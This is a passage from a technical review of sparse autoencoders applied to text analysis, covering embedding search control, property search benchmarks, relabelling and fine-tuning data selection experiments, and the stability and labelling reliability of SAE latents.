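Search engines that use embeddings have the same limitation, because they rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced SAEs trained on text embeddings, partly to give users more control over such searches. They trained them on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and machine learning papers.

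To adjust a search, a user turns one of the query's latents up or down. If the latent's activation changes from z to z′ and its direction is d, the query embedding q becomes

q′ = q + (z′ − z)d

For example, someone searching for ways to detect distant planets could turn up a latent for machine learning without rewriting the query.

O'Neill and colleagues tested editing search queries with SAE latents on 50 real queries from each field. They turned off one of the query's latents, turned up an unrelated one, and compared the ten most similar papers before and after. A language model then tried to identify the changed concepts from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query to make the same change. When the new query's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original's, identification was about 20% more accurate with the SAE than with rewriting.

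The test used only latents with very reliable labels, and the concepts it changed came from the SAE itself, whereas a real user might want a concept that has no latent. The test also didn't check whether the new results were useful, and the team left tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained an SAE with an additional loss that rewards good search results. Searching with its latents was nearly as accurate as searching with the original embeddings. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) found that embeddings reconstructed by an SAE largely preserved search results on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions.

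Other researchers treat latents like words in a search index. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, did this with latents from embeddings of whole passages, though *Latent Terms* notes that their method was substantially less accurate than the embeddings themselves. *Latent Terms* instead computes latents for each token and ranks documents with BM25, a classic formula that rewards matching terms, especially rare ones. The table shows average scores for the top ten results on 15 standard datasets, where 1 is perfect.

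| Search model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Contriever and Nomic normally reduce each text to one vector, and sparse autoencoder latents did at least as well as that vector. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, and its usual scoring did better than the latents. BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. On LIMIT, a test designed to expose the weaknesses of single vectors, the top 20 results contained 3% of the relevant documents with Contriever's usual vector, 51% with its latents, and 95% with ordinary word matching.

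Latents may also help with searches in several languages. SPLADE is a search model that assigns weights to words. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) replaced its word vocabulary with SAE latents, and in preliminary experiments the new version adapted better to multilingual search.

### Searching for a property

Standard benchmarks mostly test whether a document answers a question or covers the right subject. Jiang and colleagues tested searches for properties that a text has but may not mention, such as hedging or a particular format. They used six collections of 10,000 texts and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each. They used a language model to label the texts that matched each query.

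The SAE method finds latents whose labels are similar to the query, and a language model removes the irrelevant ones and ranks the rest. A text's score is a weighted sum of its activations on these latents. Relying almost entirely on the top latent worked poorly, because labels are imprecise and a single latent is often too narrow.

The baselines included embeddings from OpenAI and Google, Qwen3-Embedding with an instruction to find texts with the property, and BM25 with keywords from a language model. The strongest baseline used a language model to write phrases that might appear in a matching text, then searched for texts with embeddings similar to those of the phrases.

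The team measured the results by mean average precision, which is the mean of the average precision scores for all queries. To score one query, they compute the share of results that match, up to and including each matching text, and average these shares. If the only two matching texts are ranked first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Texts | OpenAI embeddings with example phrases | SAE | Both combined |
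|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The Pile | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The SAE did clearly better on three collections, about equally well on two and worse on prompts. Combining the two rankings raised the average from 0.44 for the SAE alone to 0.49. The SAE tended to rank the matching texts in a different order from the other methods, which helps explain why combining the rankings helped.

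The SAE's advantage was clearest in a search for chatbot answers stuck in a loop. Plain OpenAI embeddings returned a text about a model's memory becoming corrupted. The SAE returned a French answer that kept repeating "de la peur" and a recipe that kept listing diced tomato and onion. It had a latent for repetitive output, so it could find repetitive answers even when they didn't mention repetition.

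Scores vary widely between queries, which the averages do not show. The table lists some of the largest gains and losses, with each method's settings chosen separately for each collection.

| Texts | Property | Embeddings with example phrases | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | mixes languages | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Answers | repeats itself or is stuck in a loop | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Prompts | contains emojis | 0.07 | 0.48 |
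| Biology abstracts | reports data from natural environments | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| The Pile | asks about programming | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Prompts | asks for a story | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE works best on texts like the chatbot conversations it was trained on, but this doesn't explain why it did well on short stories and worst against the baseline on chatbot prompts. A more likely reason for the result on prompts is that many of them state the property openly. A language model can easily generate typical requests for a story or a joke, so example phrases work well. Requests for summaries were an exception, perhaps because the text to be summarised makes up most of the prompt.

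Some failures come from latents that don't quite match the query. In a search for data from natural environments, the top latent's label contrasted natural with artificial environments, so it may also have been active on laboratory studies. In a search for brief answers, the top latent was about instructions to be brief. The SAE also did badly at finding sexually explicit texts in the Pile (0.06, compared with 0.44 for the baseline), possibly because Goodfire had removed many latents for harmful content before releasing it.

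### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Running an SAE on a reader model takes much more computation than running an embedding model. On a consumer graphics card, Bommarito found that three small embedding models processed 119 to 716 documents per second, with texts cut to 512 tokens. The 9-billion-parameter reader used for topic models was far slower even on a high-end card, and the 70-billion-parameter reader used here is almost eight times as large. Once an analyst has stored the latents, however, each new search or clustering needs little computation.

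For a small collection, a judge can read every text instead. Checking 10,000 short texts for one property would cost about 90 cents at the price Movva and colleagues gave for judging restaurant reviews. Searching with latents becomes more attractive with millions of texts or hundreds of properties.

An analyst who needs only a few good examples can make up for a weaker search by having a language model rerank the results. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an average of 76% of the top ten results matched the query for the SAE, and 73% for the strongest baseline. After a language model reranked the top 50 results, both averaged 86%. The choice of search method matters more when the analyst wants to find as many matching texts as possible, because reranking can't recover a text that the search left out of the top 50.

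## Experiments that act on a finding: relabelling, retraining and data selection

An analyst who has found the texts with a certain property can change them and observe the effect, which is a stronger test than a correlation. For example, if a pattern in the training data shapes a model's behaviour, a model trained without that pattern should behave differently. Similarly, if certain properties of a prompt trigger a phrase, adding them to new prompts should make the phrase more common. These predictions would usually fail if the correlation were due to some third factor.

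Passing the test does not show that the SAE was necessary. To find out whether it was, researchers have to make the same kind of change to texts selected with another method.

### Reversing unsafe choices in LMArena

The audit of LMArena found that visitors voted against refusals, often in favour of an answer that complied with a toxic request. Movva and colleagues ranked the answer pairs by how strongly the refusal latent activated and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the top 1,000. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data.

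The reward model trained on the original labels chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Flipping the 1,000 pairs raised its accuracy on these questions to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. It also no longer predicts what LMArena's visitors like, because the developers have overruled 1,000 of their votes. Overruling them is reasonable for a developer who wants a safe chatbot, but the decision comes from the developer's values, not the data.

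The same correction changes LMArena's Elo rankings. Of 30 models, 16 had their scores change by at least 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead is expected to win 57% of its comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high scores tended to lose the most points, which the team interprets as a sign that they refuse less often.

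Asking a language model to look for unsafe choices would probably have worked about as well as using the latent to select pairs to flip, though Movva and colleagues did not report trying this. They had already used a language model to find the pairs in which either answer explicitly refused, which made up 8.8% of the dataset. A language model could also check whether each request was really harmful, whereas ranking pairs by the latent may include some unnecessary refusals.

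Cost would not have been a serious obstacle either, since judging 100,000 short texts costs about $9, and judging pairs of chatbot answers perhaps several times that. The SAE was more useful for revealing the problem, which the prompting method Inverse Constitutional AI had missed, than for choosing which pairs to flip.

### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues applied their correlation method to 10,000 examples from the data used to turn the base model Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu 3. They looked for pairs with one latent in the prompt and the other in the response. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in responses, because many responses to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct."

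The team compared different parts of the dataset and identified five properties of prompts that might trigger the sentence. It then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to Tulu 3. The model tended to write the sentence when a problem had several parts and featured a character, even for some coding problems, although the pattern had come from mathematics. Problems with a single part and no character triggered the sentence less often.

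Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat version of the same base model with different training, never wrote the sentence. The sentence appears to come from a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers gave to the model that generated the training data. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to write it too.

This experiment changed the prompts, not the training data. Retraining Tulu 3 on data without the sentence would be a more direct test, but given the comparison with Llama, the training data is the likely cause.

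A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one. Counting repeated phrases would probably have found the sentence, since its wording hardly varies. But it would not have linked the sentence to problems that have several parts and a character, and that link let the team test when the sentence appears.

### Wrong labels and a stray full stop

Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two datasets while studying SAE classifiers. One was CoLA, a benchmark of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that was active on ungrammatical text classified the sentences with an AUC of 0.76. Sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the latent classified as ungrammatical often did look ungrammatical.

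To check, the team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. Native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in CoLA's original validation, so the models may have been stricter than people.

The team then treated the majority vote as correct and compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: the single latent, a combination of 128 latents, and a logistic regression on the hidden states. All three were about equally accurate overall. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent did best and the logistic regression did worst.

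If two classifiers are equally accurate overall, the one that does better on wrongly labelled sentences must do worse on the others. A classifier is right about a wrongly labelled sentence only when it contradicts the label. Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the latent is right about 150 of those sentences and 600 of the other 750. It then contradicts 300 labels, of which only 150 are wrong, so an analyst would have to review all 300 sentences before correcting any labels.

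The other dataset contained texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent mostly active on punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, which led the team to look at how the texts ended. AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and human-written texts more often with a space. A detector trained on this data could do well using only the last character.

Logistic regression also led to both discoveries, so the SAE wasn't necessary for either. It classified some CoLA sentences as ungrammatical although they were labelled grammatical, and many of them were in fact ungrammatical. When run on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, the AI-text classifier responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was still more convenient, because its latents already had labels and public examples.

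Kantamneni and colleagues also acted on the labels by removing latents that looked irrelevant. They took two of the SAE classifiers that had done badly on texts that differed from the training texts, had a language model rank each classifier's eight latents by the relevance of their labels, and kept only the top one. The AUC on the changed texts rose by 0.02 and 0.05. This was far less than the classifiers had lost when the texts changed, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

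### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Developers teach a base model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on example prompts and responses. Large collections of examples are repetitive, so a well-chosen subset may work almost as well as the whole. If variety is what matters, developers can measure it by using latents to count the different concepts in a subset.

In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and used it in two rules for selecting tuning data. Both rules go through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest.

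- **Greedy selection** adds an example if it activates at least one latent that no selected example has activated. If the latents so far cover hotels and prices, an example about hotel breakfasts gets in, but another about hotel prices does not. When a pass through the data ends too early, the list of covered latents starts again from empty.
- **Similarity-based selection** adds an example unless it activates 80% or more of the latents covered so far.

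The team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the selected examples and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times. The table shows the percentage of instructions the model followed under strict scoring. #InsTag has a language model tag each example and looks for examples with new tags. The embedding method skips an example if its embedding is too similar to that of one already selected.

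| Source and number of examples | #InsTag | Longest instructions | Embeddings | SAE, greedy | SAE, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 34.7 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 34.3 | 40.9 | 40.4 |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | not available | 39.1 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 47.4 | 40.4 |
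| WizardLM, 5,000 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 43.3 | 44.7 |

Greedy selection beat the embedding method by 3.7 points on average, but beat taking the longest instructions by only 2.9. Length is hard to separate from variety here because both SAE rules start with the longest instructions, and the number of active latents in a text correlates with its length at 0.92. The table also has no random-selection baseline.

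As the paper states it, the similarity rule should choose nearly the same examples as taking the longest instructions. After a few additions, the covered latents far outnumber those in any single example, so almost no example could activate 80% of them. Yet the two columns differ by up to five points. Either the team's code differs from the published rule, or nearly identical data can produce differences of this size.

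Results were more one-sided on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The model trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples chosen by greedy selection won 19.6% of comparisons, against 4.9% for the embedding method and 3.4% for #InsTag. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, however, the better SAE rule beat the better length-based choice on IFEval by only one to two points.

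### Tests of data selection in 2026

Later studies tried new selection rules but did not include Yang and colleagues' method among their baselines, so its results still lack a direct replication. The largest is by Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, who chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data. They used a Matryoshka SAE on embeddings of whole conversations and looked for the set of examples that maximises

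F = Σ φ(total weighted activation of the latent), with φ(t) ≈ t^γ and γ between 0 and 1

where the sum runs over all latents. Because γ is below 1, each further example of a concept counts for less. With γ = 0.5, the first unit of activation adds 1 to the score, while the 101st adds 0.05. Examples with higher quality ratings get more weight, and narrow latents also count towards the broader latents that they usually occur with. Quotas keep the selection from containing too many short examples, which the quality ratings favour.

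The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3. DEITA combines ratings of quality and complexity with embeddings, while MIG combines the same ratings with tags from a language model.

| Model | Random | All examples | DEITA | MIG | H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 43.3 | 44.7 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| 4 billion | 55.5 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
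| 8 billion | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

The lead over MIG held up when training was repeated, averaging between 0.6 and 1.6 points on these models and 0.9 on Mistral 7B across three runs each. The lead over random selection on the largest model is less certain. The model trained on that random subset scored 67 on the knowledge test MMLU, where every other method scored about 78, so it may have been an unlucky run.

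Much of the gain comes from parts of the method that do not use the SAE. In a separate set of runs on the smallest model, removing the quality ratings and length quotas lowered the average from 46.8 to 45.1. This 1.7-point drop is more than half of the 3-point gap between H-MSAE and random selection in the table. Cui and colleagues did not test their rule with embedding clusters in place of latents, so the benefit of the SAE itself remains unclear.

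The saving in time is clearer. Selection with the SAE took 7 hours and 22 minutes, compared with almost 37 hours for MIG, which needs a language model to tag every example. Training the SAE and computing the latents accounted for just over five minutes of that. The advantage over DEITA, which is based on embeddings and took under 12 hours, was much smaller.

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, object that Yang and colleagues count a weakly active latent the same as a strong one. Their method instead favours latents that are common, strong and steady in the dataset:

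importance = mean activation × length of the latent's direction / entropy of its nonzero activations

They kept the top four latents, added a random one for variety, and chose the 100 examples in which these five were most active. The top four were the same for two datasets, which suggests they track something general about chat data.

The results were mixed. For Qwen3 8B, the SAE method won 13.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 12.0% for random examples. S2L and GRAPE, which don't use an SAE, won 14.8% and 15.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE method came first, but its win rate was below 1%, or about three wins on the test's 300 prompts.

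### Writing examples for missing concepts

If no example in a collection contains a concept, selection can't help, but a language model can write one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measure what is missing with feature activation coverage (FAC):

FAC = relevant latents active in the generated data / relevant latents active in a reference collection for the task

A language model classifies latents as relevant or not based on the texts that activate them. For each missing latent, a second model writes a few texts based on the latent's label. The team uses the SAE to pick one text that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly, and the second model uses this pair as a guide for writing more examples. The team keeps only the examples that activate the latent strongly enough.

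| Training data | Toxicity detection | Reward modelling | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 39.0 | 62.9 | 1.8 |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 71.2 | 7.2 |
| Best other synthesis method | 58.8 | 72.8 | 11.3 |
| FAC synthesis | 62.6 | 76.2 | 20.3 |

The first column measures how well the model ranks toxic queries above harmless ones, the second is accuracy, and the third is the AlpacaEval win rate adjusted for length. The lead on toxicity is within the reported variation between runs, but the lead on instruction following is large. A model trained on 2,000 synthetic examples had a win rate comparable to one trained on 300,000 examples from Magpie, another synthesis method.

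Across datasets, FAC correlated with toxicity detection performance at 0.95. Datasets with more coverage could have done better because they were bigger, so Li and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 200 and varied the share of missing latents those examples covered. Performance rose with each increase in coverage, while adding examples at a fixed level of coverage helped only a little. Filling gaps between latents also worked better than filling gaps between clusters of ordinary embeddings, which is direct evidence that the SAE helped.

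Part of the advantage over other synthesis methods may come from the reference collection, since some of those methods, such as Alpaca, had no comparable guide to what the task involves. The main comparison also omits a baseline in which a language model reads the reference collection and lists the missing concepts itself.

The synthetic data transferred between models. Examples based on Llama's latents raised toxicity detection from 28 to 47 for Mistral 7B and from 51 to 68 for Qwen2 7B.

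*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that writing safety examples for chosen latents covered 99.74% of them, more than sampling existing texts or generating safety examples at random with the same budget. The method should score well on coverage because it writes texts for particular latents and checks that those latents activate, so high coverage alone is not evidence of better training.

Li and colleagues say, based on preliminary results on mathematics and coding, that latents from a single layer may be too limited for complex reasoning. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did improve mathematical reasoning with SAEs, but it used them to choose and order existing problems for reinforcement learning.

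The SAERL method estimates how training on each problem would change a small model along the SAE's directions. It keeps problems with strong effects, drops any whose effect is similar to a stronger one, and adds back the problems that the small model always fails. It then groups the problems by their latents and orders each group from easy to hard. Most of each training batch comes from one group.

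On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SAERL used 43% of the problems and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 49.5% to 52.6%. It also reached a set level of accuracy in 42% fewer steps. IRDS, an earlier SAE method that only selected problems, reached 50.1%, about the same as selection without an SAE (50.0%). Ordering the problems by the dataset's own difficulty labels gave 50.6%. SAERL's difficulty estimates also use surface features such as length and the share of digits, so its gains can't be attributed to the latents alone.

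The same selection and order, still based on small models, raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 60.0% to 61.9%. GAINRL, which orders problems using the model's hidden states without an SAE, reached 61.4%.

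## Whether the latents and their labels can be relied on

Most known faults in SAEs can produce false hypotheses and can also cause true ones to be missed. Testing hypotheses on held-out texts can expose the false ones but cannot find those the SAE missed, and the omissions are harder to fix.

### Latents that change between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired up the latents and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B,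 the figure was 30%.

Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in the other eight. Many of these were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Any single run therefore lacks some latents that an analyst could have used.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which latents recur. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39% of their labels were about fragments of words, compared with 11% for the stable ones. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions.

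This is partly reassuring, because word fragments rarely make interesting hypotheses. But a latent that has little effect on GPT-2 can still be important to an analyst. For example, food poisoning is rare in restaurant reviews, so a latent for it would contribute little to the average reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span nearly the same subspace. The runs capture nearly the same information but divide it differently, so they offer different hypotheses. For example, one run might divide complaints about staff into rudeness and slowness, and another into counter service and telephone service.

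How stable latents are across runs depends on the training settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of latents recurred in all three runs when 64 were active per token, but only 3% did when 256 were active. Paulo and Belrose found that adding latents also reduces the overlap between runs, while longer training increases it. SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs, though Gerasimov and colleagues found that the L1 SAEs reconstruct their input less well at similar sparsity.

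The reproducibility of latents also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far fewer tokens, so a good reconstruction score does not mean that the latents are reproducible.

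HypotheSAEs often trains on far less text than this, but its SAEs are also much smaller and have at most 32 active latents per text, both of which should help stability. The most relevant evidence comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, who also worked on HypotheSAEs and who trained SAEs on text embeddings. They assume that every embedding is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set. Under further conditions, they prove that an SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

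pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active in a text, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15%. These comparisons varied the SAEs' size and training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the random seed. Common features were the most likely to persist, so an analyst can expect to find common concepts again but can be less sure of finding rare ones.

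### Whether the hypotheses change too

Two runs with different latents can still yield the same hypotheses, because several latents may relate to the same broad concept. In *SALVE* (2025), ten autoencoders with different seeds learned distinct latents but gave nearly identical results about which of a classifier's categories were hardest to suppress. This is encouraging, but the task differs from finding hypotheses in text.

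Other evidence is less favourable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trained each SAE configuration with ten seeds on synthetic data. The seed could substantially change how well the best single latent matched a known concept, but the overall trends stayed the same.

The closest thing to a direct test is an attempt to reuse the preference audit by Movva and colleagues. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reimplemented the audit's SAEs and had difficulty reproducing the reported latents with any of the embedding models or settings it tried. Many latents overlapped so much that they received nearly identical labels. Instability could explain these results, but so could differences in data or code, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the seed.

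A finding from one run can still be true if a second run doesn't produce it. One latent suggested that raters vote against refusals, but anyone can check that without using the latent. If a hypothesis from one run passes a test on held-out texts, its absence from a second run shows only that the second run would have missed it.

Because results vary between seeds, an analyst who keeps changing the seed until a hypothesis passes a significance test can produce false findings. The correction for multiple testing must then count the hypotheses from every run, including discarded runs.

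### General latents that stop activating

In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept can fail to activate on texts where a more specific latent does. For example, a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent (Chanin and colleagues, 2024, cited by Paulo and Belrose). In the related problem of feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one.

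Peng, Kleinberg and Garg measured both effects for words that begin with "a". For each beginning, the table shows the share of words that activated the general "a" latent.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", but none for "ah". Since every "ab" word also begins with "a", an SAE can activate one latent instead of two by adding the "a" direction to the "ab" latent. The "ab" latent's direction mixed 0.85 parts "ab" with 0.36 parts "a". The largest SAE was large enough for separate general and specific latents.

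Absorption distorts dataset diffing because diffing compares how often each latent is active. For example, two collections of customer messages, A and B, might contain equally many complaints, but most of those in A are about delivery, while few in B are. If the general complaint latent is inactive whenever the delivery latent is active, it will be active less often in A, and diffing will wrongly suggest that A contains fewer complaints.

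| | Collection A | Collection B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that complain | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Delivery latent active | 20% | 5% | +15 points |
| General complaint latent active | 10% | 25% | −15 points |

An analyst would wrongly conclude that B contains more complaints. A judge would find complaints in 30% of each collection and reject the hypothesis.

Absorption can also hide a real difference. Suppose that 40% of messages in A are complaints, compared with 20% in B. The general latent is active only on complaints that have no specific latent. These make up 10% of messages in each collection, so the general latent shows no difference. The remaining complaints divide evenly among ten specific latents, each active in 3% of A's messages and 1% of B's. Jiang and colleagues ignore differences below 3 points, so their procedure would discard all ten latents and miss the 20-point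 difference in complaints. They acknowledge absorption as a limitation of their method.

HypotheSAEs has a similar weakness, since a lasso limited to 20 latents cannot select every narrow one. Training a second, smaller SAE, as Movva and colleagues did for the headlines, may recover the general concept.

A small SAE can have the opposite fault and merge several concepts into one latent. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent was active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. If only the texts about the films were correlated with an outcome, the other texts would weaken the latent's correlation with it.

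When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg raised the number of active latents allowed in the smaller SAEs from 32 to 128, the same as in the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared for the "a" words. But more active latents also make an SAE less stable across seeds, so no single setting solves both problems.

### Labels that miss the concept

An accurate latent is of little use with a wrong label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate the ways in which labels fail, using three measures that matter for text analysis:

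- Clarity is high if texts that a language model writes from the label activate the latent more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if existing texts that contain the labelled concept activate the latent more strongly than other texts do.
- Purity is high if the texts that activate the latent most strongly nearly all contain the concept.

One latent responded to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its label was only "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the activating texts contained the word, but low on clarity because a model asked to write about belts writes about clothing. Another latent was labelled "each", which fitted some of its activating texts, but many unrelated words also activated it.

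The belt example shows how one bad label can cause both kinds of harm. If job applicants who have years of experience "under their belt" get more interviews, the latent will predict interviews, but an analyst who relies on the label will test whether mentions of belts predict them. The judge will rightly reject that hypothesis, and the analyst will miss the finding about experience.

Puri and colleagues compared labels from the public website Neuronpedia with their own, for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

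| SAE and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents, public labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 latents, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 latents, public labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 latents, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Labels fitted the larger SAE less well, probably because its concepts were finer and harder to put into words. A larger SAE may recover more concepts but have less accurate labels for them. Writing the labels with GPT-4o instead of the smallest Llama tested raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61. Showing the labeller 50 activating texts instead of five raised it only from 0.56 to 0.60.

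Labels written by newer models beat public labels by a wider margin than before. On one measure in *SAEExplainer* (2026), public labels scored 33.9, labels from GPT-5 scored 52.5, and labels from a model trained for the task scored 58.4. By that measure, an analyst who relabels with a strong general model can get about three quarters of the improvement that the trained model gives.

A label can also be right for one kind of text and wrong for another. A latent that activates on step-by-step instructions might be labelled "recipes" based on chatbot conversations, but that label would be wrong when the latent activates on dosage instructions in medical records. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled every latent using the Pile and chatbot conversations, searches by property improved on collections similar to those texts. Relabelling therefore works best with examples from the collection under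 study.

### Missing latents and safety audits

About 6% of the latents in the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used had no label. They suggest this may be because the supplier, Goodfire, removed a significant portion of the features it considered harmful.

If the missing 6% of latents concern violence, abuse or weapons, a safety audit would lose the concepts it is looking for, though losing 6% at random would matter little to most analyses. Dataset diffing might report only differences in tone and formatting between two chatbots, even if they differed sharply in how often they help with dangerous requests. Finding no harmful content would then be weak evidence that the texts contain none.

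An auditor can test for this gap by adding a few dozen harmful texts to one collection and checking whether the method finds them. For known dangers, having a judge look for them directly is safer. For unknown dangers, an auditor can avoid the supplier's filter by training an SAE on the audited data. The LMArena audit found the preference for unsafe answers with such an SAE.

Even an unfiltered SAE will miss rare concepts. In the synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, described earlier, the true features varied widely in frequency, as they do in real data, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. TopK, the design HypotheSAEs uses, did best, but it recovered only 43% of all features, compared with 99.9% when every feature was equally common.

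### Comparisons with random baselines

If an SAE with random parts scored as well as a trained one, the trained SAE's scores would be poor evidence that training had found anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested three such baselines on real language models. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random. The second let training move each decoder direction, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder's directions at random, so training could adjust only the decoder and each latent's activation threshold.

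In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 for detecting known concepts, where the SAEs scored 0.72, and 0.73 for editing facts in a model's output, where the SAEs scored 0.72. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment against SAEs.

The second baseline, which is only partly random, came closest on reconstruction and interpretability. Training can still account for 36% of the squared length of a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, and this baseline's encoder is trained without restriction. The third baseline is more relevant to text analysis, because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. In the earlier test of an SAE with entirely random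 weights, labels did little better than guessing.

The third baseline was closer to a trained SAE at detecting known concepts, with an accuracy of 0.65 against the SAE's 0.70 in one setting. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that an SAE's latents can receive plausible labels even when the language model it was trained on has random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with a random GPT-2, but found that almost no latents recurred across seeds, whereas a large share did with the trained model. Stability across seeds can therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one when label scores cannot.

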